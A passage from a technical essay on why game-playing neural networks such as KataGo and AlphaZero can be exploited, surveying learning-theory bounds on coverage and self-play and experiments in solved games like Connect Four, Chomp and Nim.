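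This also limits what Shafahi and colleagues' theorem can show about Go. If the labels are "won" and "lost", the theorem implies that most positions with one of the labels are close to positions with the other. That would be a fact about Go that holds even for a perfect solver, so it would not be evidence of a flaw in any network. Only the theorems about actual mistakes are relevant to exploitability.

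An opponent can change the board only by adding one stone at a time and removing stones that it captures, and the program replies after each move. The nearest board that the program misjudges may differ from the current one by a dozen stones that no sequence of legal moves could rearrange. Each point is also either empty, black or white, so an opponent can't spread a tiny change over hundreds of points as an attacker does with an image.

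In an online discussion with KataGo's author, David Wu, one commenter called Gilmer and colleagues' paper irrelevant to Go. The commenter objected to a second paper because its attack targeted a fixed policy, whereas tree search improves the policy while the program runs and should be complete in the limit. With a fixed number of visits and a fixed random seed, the network and search together are still one fixed policy, so theorems about mistakes could apply to it. But the relevant mistakes are those of the network and search combined, so a misjudged position close to the current one does no harm unless it changes the move that the search selects.

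Search can also make the network's errors more damaging, because it favours lines that the network rates highly, including those that lead to overrated positions.

### Steering instead of editing

The theorems limit the attacker to small changes because a large change can alter the correct answer. If the attacker replaces a picture of a dog with one of a butterfly, a classifier that answers "butterfly" is right. A game has no such limit, so an opponent may take the board as far from normal play as the rules and the program's replies allow, and a win from there still counts.

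Talagrand's bound can also apply to the opponent's moves instead of the board. Suppose an opponent uses one random number to choose each of its 150 moves. These numbers really are independent, and against a deterministic program they determine the whole game. If the program made a decisive mistake in one in a thousand such games, then 99% of games could be turned into one with a decisive mistake by changing at most 42 of the numbers.

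*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that in such settings an attacker can find the changes in polynomial time if mistakes are not too rare. Attacking is easier in a game like Go, because every game starts from the same empty board and an opponent who finds one winning sequence in a thousand practice games can repeat it. The theorems about images, by contrast, have to cover most starting images.

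Decisive mistakes against random play are probably much rarer than that. If errors are independent and occur at the tiny rate discussed earlier, a random opponent would encounter one in at most about 1 in 10^68 games. Talagrand's bound then gives a distance of at least 155 changed numbers, more than the 150 moves in the game, so it guarantees nothing. A winning sequence could still exist, and the opponent would be free to play it, so an exploit doesn't require concentration. Concentration also gives little help in finding an exploit that random play almost never reaches.

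An opponent trying to steer the program into a mistake has to deal with its reply to every move, and moves that only set up a trap usually weaken the opponent's position elsewhere. The mistake has to be large enough to outweigh those losses and belong to a pattern that the opponent can aim for. Wu estimates that the large rings of stones behind the best-known attack on KataGo occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, but an opponent can spend most of the game building one.

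## Learning theory on agents that train on their own games

Large rings of stones are so rare in ordinary Go games that they had little influence on KataGo's training. A program that learns from its own games weighs each kind of position by how often it appears in them, but an opponent can make a rare kind appear in every game. Learning theory gives an upper limit on what the opponent gains. Some forms of self-play provably reduce that gain to zero, but the proofs assume a separate table entry for every position, which no program for a game like Go can have.

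### How training weighs rare positions

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error over the positions in its training games, so errors on one class of positions count in proportion to how often that class appears. Suppose a pattern appears in one training game in 1,000, and the program makes a decisive mistake every time it appears but never otherwise. The program plays 99.9% of its training games without a decisive mistake, but an opponent who can force the pattern wins every game.

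Fixing the mistake would barely lower the average error. AlphaZero's network learns to predict results by minimising squared error. If it predicts a certain win (+1) in a position that leads to a loss (−1), the squared error is 4, the largest possible. At a frequency of 0.001, such errors add only 0.004 to the average. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, measured an average squared error of 0.196 for an AlphaZero-style network in Connect Four. A blind spot of this size would account for at most about 2% of such an error.

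Low weight does not always prevent learning. Ten million training games would contain the pattern 10,000 times, and a network with spare capacity can learn from that many examples if they are informative. In self-play they may not be, because both sides use the same network. If the network wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, the opponent may never try to capture the group, and the results of those games then reinforce the mistake.

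### A limit on the opponent's gain

Let d(s) be the amount by which the program's move in position s lowers the value of the game from its side. A correct move has d(s) = 0. Against any opponent, the program falls short of the value of the game by the sum of these drops, minus whatever the opponent gives back through its own mistakes. Let ν(s) be the average number of times per game that s arises against a best response, and σ(s) the same number in training. If ν(s) is never more than C times σ(s), then

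exploitability ≤ Σ ν(s)·d(s) ≤ C · Σ σ(s)·d(s)

The last sum is the program's average total drop per training game. Theorists call C the concentrability coefficient. If the mistake in the example turns a draw into a loss, the average drop is 0.001. If we treat the pattern as a single position, C is 1,000 and the bound is 1, which equals the opponent's gain.

C can grow exponentially with the length of the game because the probabilities of the opponent's moves multiply. If reaching a position takes ten moves that the training opponent plays 1% of the time each, the position arises in one of 10^20 training games. Even if the training opponent chooses the required move half the time, C reaches 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, after 75 turns. If the training opponent never plays one of the required moves, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

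Positions that the program's own moves rule out have ν(s) = 0, so they do not affect C. The program chooses its moves in much the same way in training as in a match, so mainly the opponent's choices raise the ratio. A large C alone does not make a program exploitable, because C only multiplies the program's errors. For example, the player who copies moves in Node Kayles has d(s) = 0 in every reachable position, including those it has never seen.

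The bound is also pessimistic for a network whose errors follow patterns. If a network treats all large rings alike, the relevant ratio is how much more often an opponent can produce any large ring than one appeared in training. That ratio may be 1,000 even if each exact position is 10^20 times as frequent as in training.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, use a stricter coefficient, the largest ratio over all policies of both players. They note that it can be as large as the number of positions. Some dependence on this coefficient is unavoidable, because a known hard example for a single player is also a two-player game in which one side has no influence. Bounds that use the largest error in any position, instead of the average error, avoid the ratio. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*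 (2013) gives such bounds, but notes that computing them is practically impossible when there are many positions.

Errors seem to be more common in positions that a program rarely reaches in its own games. Kong and colleagues' AlphaZero-style Connect Four program matched a perfect solver on 78.5% of moves in its own games, but in only 58.9% of positions from random play.

### What a fixed set of games must contain

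Offline learning theory asks what a learner can find out from a fixed collection of games. A collection covers a pair of policies if it includes every situation that can arise when they meet. With a single player, covering the optimal policy is enough to learn it. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that this fails with two players. In their example, one player picks a row to make the payoff large while the other picks a column to make it small:

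| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data include every combination except row 2 with column 1. The optimal choices are row 1 and column 1 if the missing payoff is 0, and row 2 and column 2 if it is 1. The data cover both pairs, but the row player cannot tell which payoff is real, even with more data of the same kind. The row player can do no better than choose each row half the time, which falls 0.125 short of the game's value in either case.

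Cui and Du call the sufficient condition unilateral concentration. It requires the data to cover everything that can happen when either player follows an optimal policy and the other does anything. They also prove that no weaker condition is enough, even when players take turns.

For the optimal policy in Takizawa's Connect Four count, the data must cover all 342 million reachable positions, but one perfectly played game contains at most 43 of them.

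Even an ideal collection would cover these positions thinly. A board can hold between 0 and 42 discs, so at least 8 million of the positions must have the same number of discs. A training game passes through at most one of those, so at least one of them arises in no more than one training game in 8 million. An opponent can force that position, so the coefficient for this policy is at least 8 million.

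With n games, Cui and Du's method gets within about √(C·S·H³/n) of equilibrium in a turn-based game with S positions and H moves, ignoring constants and logarithms. It handles limited data through pessimism, lowering each player's estimates of the value of options with few examples.

These theorems treat the payoffs of untried moves as unknown. A Go program has the rules, so it can sometimes work out those payoffs by search. This works for a short tactical fight, but not for a question that takes 50 moves to settle. There the search relies on the network's estimates, so the missing examples matter again.

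### Coverage that a learner can check

Unilateral coverage is difficult to use in practice because checking whether the data suffice to find an equilibrium requires knowing the equilibrium. Chen and Zhang (2026) describe this problem as circular in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*. They instead require the data to cover what happens when one player deviates from a known reference policy and the others follow it. If the reference policy is a program's current network, the data must cover the positions that an attacker could reach against that network.

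In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace pessimism with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, divided by a chosen number η. They show that with this penalty the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of games, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many games instead of a hundred times as many. They still assume unilateral coverage, as well as completeness, which means that the function approximator can represent the values obtained by looking one step ahead from its own estimates.

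The faster rate applies to the game with the penalty, in which the opponent is also penalized for unusual moves. If the reference policy plays a move 1% of the time, an opponent who always plays it incurs a penalty of ln(100)/η, or about 4.6/η. With η = 1, this penalty is larger than the difference between a loss and a win, so the measured gap could be zero for a program that loses every game to that move.

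A larger η reduces the penalty but weakens the guarantee. Chen and Zhang's bound for one-shot games with m players contains the factor e^(ηm). Reducing the penalty for the 1% move to 0.1 requires η = 46, which makes the factor about 10^40 with two players. The theory is therefore much better suited to opponents who play roughly like the reference policy than to adversarial ones.

### Noise and varied starting positions

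A program that trains by self-play can change how it gathers games as it learns, which can exponentially reduce the number of games it needs. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single player who collects data with a policy fixed in advance may need on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² games to come within ε of the optimum, where A is the number of moves available, S is the number of states and H is the length of a game. The number can still be exponential if the player starts with a nearly optimal policy.

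A combination lock with 20 digits shows how much partial feedback can help a search. Random guesses open it once in 10^20 tries on average. If the lock clicks after each correct digit, someone can find the digits one at a time, in at most 200 tries. A self-play program can learn step by step like this only if its results or its network's estimates improve before it has found the whole sequence of correct moves.

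The simplest way to widen coverage is to play some moves at random. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) had their Connect Four program do this 30% of the time. With seven moves available, the program then plays each one with a probability of at least 4.3%. At that rate, a particular sequence of three such moves occurs about once in 12,700 attempts, and a sequence of ten about once in 5 × 10^13.

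Random moves also cause a problem in AlphaZero, because it learns from the final results of games and a random blunder may have decided them. Boige and colleagues avoid this by training on the value of the best move one step ahead, so random moves affect which positions the network sees but not the values it learns to predict.

Trudeau and Bowling changed the starting positions instead. AlphaZero begins every training game from the normal starting position and chooses moves by lottery only early in the game. In their tuned version, this meant the first ten moves in Connect Four and the first two in 9 × 9 Go. Their variant, Go-Exploit, starts many games from an archive of positions that earlier games visited or that the search examined. These games are shorter, so the same amount of play produces more final results to learn from. They tested four versions of the archive:

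| | Connect Four: AlphaZero → Go-Exploit | 9 × 9 Go: AlphaZero → Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Games completed per training step | 147 → more than 323 | 75 → more than 147 |
| Squared error on positions visited in play | 0.196 → 0.151–0.170 | 0.293 → 0.214–0.241 |
| Squared error on positions seen in search | 0.161 → 0.108–0.136 | 0.244 → 0.165–0.179 |
| Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero after training | 59–64% | 64–67% |

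The network predicted results better even in games from the normal starting position, where AlphaZero had done all its training. KataGo also varies its openings and sometimes branches off from earlier games. When Trudeau and Bowling added those techniques to AlphaZero in Connect Four, they helped much less than the archive did.

They measured playing strength and how well each network predicted the results of its own play, not exploitability. An archive makes a trap easier to reach only if training returns to the right positions. Suppose a trap takes ten unusual moves, each played with probability 4.3%. If a program has stored the position after the fifth move, games started from there reach the trap about once in 7 million. But Go-Exploit picks from its archive uniformly. With a million stored positions, it would pick that one about once in a million draws, so the trap would appear only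 about once in 7 × 10^12 games, unless many other stored positions led to it.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

Wide coverage doesn't guarantee progress, because each version of a program may improve only against its predecessor. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors player always chooses rock, and each new version learns a best response to the last. The second version always chooses paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats the one before it in every round, but they all have the maximum exploitability of 1.

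Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that this process cannot settle in a game where optimal play requires randomising. Go has an optimal policy that needs no randomness, so a program that reached it could stay there. But imperfect Go programs can beat one another in a cycle, and a new version that beats its predecessor may have reopened a weakness that an earlier version had fixed.

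### Learning from the whole history

One remedy is to respond to all past play instead of only the latest version's. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. In rock-paper-scissors, the players may still cycle through the three moves in ever longer runs, but each move's share of the history approaches a third. The guarantee covers the average of all past policies, whereas AlphaZero keeps only its latest network.

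Fictitious play can converge very slowly. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap to equilibrium after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a counterexample with ten options for each player, where the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Earlier counterexamples relied on breaking ties between equally good responses in an unhelpful way, but in Wang's game no ties occur after the first round.

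Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that no general limit of this kind exists. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 options per player where the gap after t rounds shrinks as t^(−1/k). For k = 8, each player has 76 options, and reducing the gap tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds.

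Regret minimisation has a much better guarantee. A player's regret is how much more the best single strategy would have earned against the same opposing moves. If each player's average regret is at most ε, their average policies are within 2ε of equilibrium, measured by the total that both players could gain by switching strategies. Dinh and colleagues describe a standard method, multiplicative weights, which keeps a weight for each strategy and raises the weights of those that would have done well. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret after T rounds with N strategies is at most √(ln(N)/(2T)).

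For a million strategies and ε = 0.01, about 69,000 rounds are enough. Connect Four has at least 2^(1.1 × 10^12) deterministic policies, for which the formula gives about 4 × 10^15 rounds, and the method would also have to update a weight for every policy in every round. Counterfactual regret minimisation, developed for poker, avoids this by tracking regret separately at each decision point, but it still needs a table entry for every decision point.

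### Adding one best response at a time

Double oracle keeps a small population of strategies for each player. It computes the equilibrium of the game restricted to these populations, finds each player's best response in the full game and adds it to that player's population. When neither best response gains anything, the equilibrium of the restricted game is also an equilibrium of the full game. If both players start with only rock in rock-paper-scissors, they add paper, then scissors, and finish by mixing all three equally.

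The method always finishes, because every round adds at least one new strategy and the game has only finitely many. In large games, researchers replace exact best responses with opponents trained by reinforcement learning, an approach called policy-space response oracles. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds often produce strong play, even in games too large to enumerate.

They also prove that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds. In one of their games, two players each choose a number from 0 to 2^k − 1 by secretly picking its k binary digits. The larger number scores 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. Both players should choose the largest number. But the best response to any mix of numbers is at most one above the largest in that mix, so the populations climb one step at a time. With k = 30 and random starting numbers, this takes at least 360 million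 rounds on average. Until a population includes the largest number, a player who chooses that number beats everything in the population.

This result holds however double oracle breaks ties, but it requires hidden moves. Zhang and Sandholm's version with full observation has no bonus for winning by one, so every larger number is an equally good response. Double oracle is then slow only if it keeps choosing the smallest of them. If it picked one at random, it would reach the top in roughly 20 rounds.

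The result for tree-shaped games also depends on double oracle making unhelpful choices among equilibria, and it no longer holds if double oracle adds only responses that gain at least some fixed amount. Players move simultaneously in all these games, so none of the theorems is directly about Go. Variants of double oracle for tree-shaped games finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the tree, but Go's tree is far too large for that to help.

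### What a shared network gives up

The proofs for fictitious play, regret minimisation and double oracle assume that a player can change its move in one situation without affecting the others. A network uses the same weights everywhere, so training against one exploit can undo what it learned about another. Averaging past policies is also harder with networks. One can store every old network and pick one at random for each game, or train a new network to imitate the mixture. A network trained to imitate the mixture from sampled games may copy it poorly in positions that rarely come up.

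Exact double oracle stops when no opponent can gain. If a trained opponent only approximates the best response, the process may stop because training failed to find an exploit that exists.

Value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each position's value with the best value available one move later, also loses its guarantee of exact values when a network replaces a table. Boige and colleagues note that with a table, it finds every value exactly after at most as many passes as the game has moves, which is 42 for Connect Four. With a network, each pass improves only the sampled positions, and errors in one estimate can spread to others. Such training can diverge in theory, although theirs remained stable.

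Recent guarantees for function approximation avoid these problems by making assumptions about how well the learner fits its data. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) assumes that the learner's fitting errors are limited as it gathers new games. It verifies this assumption in a model where the learner can draw fresh, independent samples of the positions that current play visits. In real self-play, successive positions come from the same game and are strongly related.

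Zhao and colleagues' bound separates the effects of training from those of network design. It applies to policies that score each move by a weighted sum of features, a simpler design than a deep network. One part of the error shrinks with more training steps and another with more samples. But a third part, the approximation error, depends only on how well the best available weights fit the task.

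The bound multiplies the square root of the approximation error by roughly C^(3/2). With C = 1,000, the error must be about 10^(−11) to bring that term down to 0.1, even before counting the other factors. More self-play does not reduce this error, so the coverage argument still depends on what a network of a given size can represent.

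## Experiments in games that can be checked exactly

A network that misjudges a position may have too few weights to represent the right answer, or it may never have had useful training on that position. These causes are hard to tell apart in Go because nobody knows the right answer. In a small solved game, a perfect solver gives the right answer, and an experimenter can change the training while keeping the network fixed. Most of these experiments suggest that the errors come from training rather than size. But many of them report how often a program agrees with a solver, which can be a poor guide to whether an opponent can exploit the program.

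### Disagreements that cost nothing

Kong and colleagues trained each of their AlphaZero-style Connect Four programs on about 14,000 self-play games. They measured an agreement rate of 78.5% over 2,165 moves in 60 games. Every game had at least one disagreement, and the first came at about the second move on average.

Their solver scores a win higher the sooner it comes and a loss higher the longer it takes, and a move counts as correct only if it has the best available score. A program that wins in ten moves instead of eight is therefore marked down, although its opponent gains nothing from the delay.

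One of the games that Kong and colleagues print move by move shows the effect. The program disagreed with the solver on 8 of 39 moves. Three of those moves only hastened a loss or delayed a win. The other five changed the result:

| Move | Player | Result with perfect play, for that player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | win → loss |
| 10 | Second | win → draw |
| 11 | First | draw → loss |
| 14 | Second | win → draw |
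| 22 | Second | draw → loss |

If only these five count as errors, the program's score in this game rises from 79% to 87%. The first player can force a win only by opening in the centre column. The program's first error was to open in the column next to the edge, which lets the second player force a win. If it always opens there, that error alone makes its exploitability as first player 2, the maximum, however well it plays afterwards. Conversely, a program that always won by the slowest route could disagree with the solver on most moves and still have an exploitability of zero.

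The same game shows how self-play can teach a network the wrong values. The first player had a lost position after one move but still won, so AlphaZero's training would label that player's early positions as wins. Across the 60 games, the solver classified 814 positions as lost for the player to move, and that player went on to win from 117 of them.

### Why a perfect opponent can miss a weakness

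Boige and colleagues avoid the problem of slow wins by playing their programs against a solver and looking only at the results. They use Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Play starts from 406 Connect Four positions four moves into the game, or 128 Hex positions two moves in. The error rate is the share of games in which the program gets a worse result than it would have with perfect play from the starting position.

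This measure can still understate exploitability, because a perfect opponent punishes the program's mistakes but doesn't steer play toward positions where the program makes them. Suppose the program has a winning position and its opponent can choose between two moves. After the first, the program needs 12 more moves to win and plays them correctly. After the second, it could win in 4, but it misses the winning reply. The Connect Four solver chooses the first move because it delays defeat longest, and so it loses, while a best response would choose the second and avoid defeat. The Hex solver reports only wins and losses, so it picks arbitrarily between losing moves and would choose the second only by chance.

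Computing an exact best response would remove this doubt, and it looks feasible in Connect Four. Takizawa counted about 342 million reachable positions for a fixed optimal policy. If another program can reach a similar number of positions and looks one move ahead, it needs at most seven network evaluations per position, or 2.4 billion in total. That takes less than seven hours at 100,000 evaluations a second. A program that uses 512 visits per move would take about 20 days at the same speed. Neither Kong and colleagues nor Boige and colleagues report such a calculation.

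Average scores also depend on where the test positions come from. Boige and colleagues compiled two sets of 1,500 Connect Four positions, one from random play and the other from a solver playing itself with occasional random moves. Random play produces many positions that a program's own moves would prevent. Near-optimal play stays closer to normal games but will include few of the strange positions an attacker might aim for. Neither average measures how well a program plays in the worst position an opponent can force.

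Kong and colleagues' figure of 58.9% for random play comes from only 56 positions. The drop from 78.5% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so small a sample, but it doesn't show how many of those positions an opponent could bring about.

### Perfect results from a network with bad estimates

Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions to test them all. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on it for 500,000 games, with 25 visits per move. The programs soon achieved optimal results against a perfect opponent. The researchers then compared the network's estimate for every legal position with the true value.

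In about 4% of positions the squared error was above 3. Values run from −1 to 1, so an error that large means the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions rarely or never reached in training. Grupen and colleagues measured how badly the network generalises by its average squared error, which was 1.44. A network that predicted a draw in every position would do better, since its squared error could never exceed 1.

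To test how much of this was due to coverage, they trained another version of AlphaZero on games that began from random legal positions. The very large errors almost disappeared. AlphaZero could therefore learn good estimates for these positions, but ordinary self-play had not provided the right examples.

Another remedy used the board's symmetries. The researchers rotated or reflected each training position, or swapped the players' pieces, and added the version whose estimate differed most from the original's. They also made the program choose some of its moves from the value estimates alone. Together these changes reduced the share of very large errors to 0.6% and the generalisation error to 0.64.

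The programs played optimally despite the bad estimates. In one example, the network gave the highest probability to a winning move while predicting that the player would lose. Search can also correct an estimate by looking ahead, and the program's normal moves keep it out of many unfamiliar positions.

Grupen and colleagues trained a program on 7.5 million games of Connect Four, more than 500 times as many as Kong and colleagues. They then had the program play itself 100,000 times while making it choose the moves its search rated lowest. This uncovered 52,768 distinct endgame positions where the network's estimate favoured the wrong player. The average squared error was 2.36, equivalent to an estimate of about −0.54 for a won position. Long training had not removed the network's misjudgements. But a program choosing freely would avoid many of the moves that led to these positions, so the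 forcing claim needs more evidence.

### Teaching the same network with a solver

Kong and colleagues used Chomp for a cleaner test of capacity. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. The first player can force a win on every board with more than one square.

The first player can win easily on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. AlphaZero played this strategy perfectly in the self-play games that Kong and colleagues print for 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards. On 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 boards, the strategy fails because the row and column have different lengths, and the program made mistakes in every game.

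The number of positions does not explain the difference. A 10 × 10 board has 184,756 positions, and a 9 × 10 board has only half as many. The network's residual blocks, which make up most of it, have about 2.7 million weights. That is 29 for every position on the 9 × 10 board, which should be enough to store a perfect strategy.

Kong and colleagues then kept the network, the search and the number of self-play games the same, but added labels from a solver showing the best moves in the positions reached during training. The table compares programs with and without these labels.

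| Game and training | Games without an error | Agreement in own games | Agreement from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9 × 10, self-play | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, with solver labels | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10 × 11, self-play | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10 × 11, with solver labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four, self-play | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
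| Connect Four, with solver labels | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |

In Chomp, a move counts as correct if it leaves the opponent in a lost position, however long the win will take, so every disagreement gives up a winning position. The perfect score on the 10 × 11 board shows that a network of this size can play a whole game correctly, so lack of capacity cannot explain why self-play alone failed in all 60 games.

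Even that program may be exploitable. It made 793 correct moves in a row as first player, but only while playing against itself, and it chose wrongly in 6 of the 35 random positions. A different opponent might steer it into one of those 6. Computing an exact best response would show whether the program is exploitable, and would be quick in a game with about 353,000 positions.

The Chomp programs trained on only 7,000 games each, with 800 visits per move, so their failure without labels does not show that self-play would still fail after millions of games. The labels also helped much less in Connect Four. In the one game that Kong and colleagues print for the program trained with labels, all three marked errors changed the result.

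### Learning values one move ahead

Boige and colleagues also trained the same network in two ways, with AlphaZero and with approximate value iteration, which learns from the best move one step ahead instead of the final result. In Connect Four, both methods used the same network body of about a million weights, the same number of training examples and 2.4 million updates. They trained value iteration 20 times on each game and AlphaZero five times at each of five search budgets, from 32 to 512 visits.

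Value iteration gave more accurate estimates than AlphaZero at every budget in both Connect Four and Hex. Training it for Connect Four took about two hours, usually on one older graphics card, compared with about two days for AlphaZero with 512 visits. In head-to-head matches against the 512-visit AlphaZero, value iteration looked only one move ahead and averaged −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Its error rate against the solver was close to that of the best AlphaZero versions in Connect Four and lower than that of every AlphaZero version in Hex.

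AlphaZero's larger errors therefore came from its training, although its network also had to learn move probabilities. The experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage, because value iteration used both more random moves and different training targets. When the researchers kept AlphaZero's search and move probabilities but replaced its value estimates with those from value iteration, the error rate fell throughout the range of visits they tested, so search had not fully compensated for AlphaZero's poor estimates.

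The experiments also included games with no board. A generator builds a random tree of moves from the top down. At each position, one randomly chosen move preserves the position's value, and the others lead to random values that are no better for the player to move. The network receives only the list of moves so far, so it cannot rely on shapes that recur across a board. The trees had 20 turns with 2 options each, 10 turns with 5, or 5 turns with 20, which allows between one million and ten million lines of play. Value iteration again learned more accurate estimates than AlphaZero in all three kinds of tree. In the deep, narrow trees, this improved its choice of moves less, because AlphaZero's search could make up for some of the errors in its estimates.

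The advantage in playing strength did not extend to the larger games of Othello and 9 × 9 Go, for which the researchers had no practical solver. There, one-move-ahead play fared worse against MiniZero, an existing AlphaZero program using 200 visits. Replacing MiniZero's value estimates with the researchers' estimates still made it stronger. Looking one move ahead had been nearly sufficient in Connect Four, so a result about the benefit of search in a small game may not hold in a larger one.

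### Nim with more heaps

Zhou and Riis tested increasingly large versions of Nim. The smallest starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, and each larger version adds a heap of the next odd size. They used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 128 units. The value accuracy in the table is how often the network correctly classified a position as won or lost.

| Heaps | Positions | Visits per move | Value accuracy |
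|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

Accuracy does fall with more heaps, but the 90% accuracy with five heaps is no better than calling every position won. Exactly 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions have an exclusive-or of zero and are lost for the player to move, so that constant answer would also score 90%. With six or seven heaps, it would be right in more than 91% of all positions, far more often than the trained networks were.

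The network's choice of moves is better evidence. With five heaps, it gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning first move, which removes the heap of 9. With seven heaps, its probabilities were almost uniform. Of the search's more than 4 million visits, 1.15% went to taking 7 from the heap of 11 and 0.65% to taking 11 from the heap of 13, although both moves win. Anyone who knows the exclusive-or rule can beat a program that opens with a losing move.

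Zhou and Riis also give a five-heap example that looks just as serious. In the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap. The network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking 8 instead, and the winning move received only about nine of 4.2 million visits.

But no opponent can profit from this mistake. When the program moves first, it removes the heap of 9, so the position can't arise. When it moves second, the opponent can create the position by taking 2 from the heap of 7, but that gives up a winning position. The program then misses the chance to win and loses a game it would have lost anyway against perfect play.

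Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause. In one, they replaced the network with lookup tables and left the rest of the five-heap training unchanged. The tables gave the right move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network. Most of the network's errors therefore came from how it generalised. The tables could store a perfect answer for every position, so their remaining errors must have come from the training.

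In the other experiment, each player could take objects only from their own heaps. The best policy is to take one object at a time, to make one's moves last as long as possible. The same kind of network learned this within ten rounds of training. The heaps, and therefore the number of possible arrangements, were the same as in ordinary five-heap Nim, so the ordinary version could not have been hard because of its size.

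Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to difficulty representing parity. But they chose an LSTM partly because it can represent parity in principle, and a failure to learn the rule would explain their results at least as well. They tested only this design, with at most 100 visits per move in training.

### Networks that nobody trained

A network can play a small game perfectly if its weights do not have to come from training. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, asked a language model to work out every weight from the rules, without any training data. Separately written solvers then checked the ten networks and found that six chose a move that preserved the game's value in every reachable position. These six played Nim, Wythoff's game, tic-tac-toe, Dots and Boxes, and reduced versions of Connect Four and Othello.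 The largest of these games has 104,399 positions.

The check covered only wins, draws and losses, so slow wins did not count as errors. All six networks play without search and have an exploitability of exactly zero, so they are counterexamples to the claim that every neural network is exploitable.

The networks combine general rules, such as taking an immediate win, with a built-in table of exceptions. For every 1,000 positions, the table needed 7 entries in the reduced Connect Four, 18 in tic-tac-toe, 47 in the reduced Othello, 136 in Dots and Boxes and none in Nim. It needed 890 in Wythoff's game, even though mathematicians have long known a short formula for that game's lost positions. The size of the table therefore measures how much this construction compressed the game, not how much any network would need.

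Two chess endgames were much harder. The networks succeeded in 84.9% and 100% of cases on one-move tactics, but in only 0.57% and 9.13% when playing the endgame against a resisting opponent. A network with a table entry for every position would play both endgames perfectly, so the difficulty was finding a compact rule. Search helped here too, and a player that used the same hand-written evaluation but looked ahead one move for each side beat the plain network in every game.

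All of these games are small enough that a network could memorize every position instead of learning general rules. A network cannot do that for Go, so an experiment with 100,000 positions cannot show whether some compact set of rules is good enough for Go. On full-size boards, Garrido Merchán could only test a sample of play.

### Varying capacity and measuring exploitability

In games with hidden information, researchers have measured exploitability itself while changing how many situations a program can distinguish. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) does this with a version of Goofspiel, in which players secretly bid numbered cards for prizes. With five cards each, up to 30 private situations can fit what both players know. The paper's program, LAMIR, learns a model of the game from play, sorts these situations into a limited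 number of groups and solves a small part of the simplified game before each move.

For each setting, the researchers trained ten copies on 100,000 games and computed the exact exploitability every 1,000 games over the last 20,000. Given enough groups, LAMIR was less exploitable than Regularized Nash Dynamics, a policy-gradient method that was trained on the same number of games and plays without search. Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's weights directly to make successful moves more likely.

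The program needed fewer groups than there were situations. In a separate test that replaced the learned grouping with an exact clustering method, allowing more than 10 groups made little difference with five cards. With six cards, where up to 168 situations can occur together, allowing more than about 20 made little difference. In another bidding game, Oshi-Zumo, five groups were enough to represent as many as 625 situations without losing anything important.

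More groups could not fix every problem. In the larger versions of Goofspiel, grouping situations only by their legal moves discarded distinctions that good play requires. In five-card Goofspiel, LAMIR had 30 groups for the 30 situations and learned to keep them all apart, but it was still exploitable. This is the clearest case in these experiments of exploitability remaining despite sufficient capacity. Kubíček and Lisý attribute it mainly to errors in the payoffs that LAMIR's learned model predicted.

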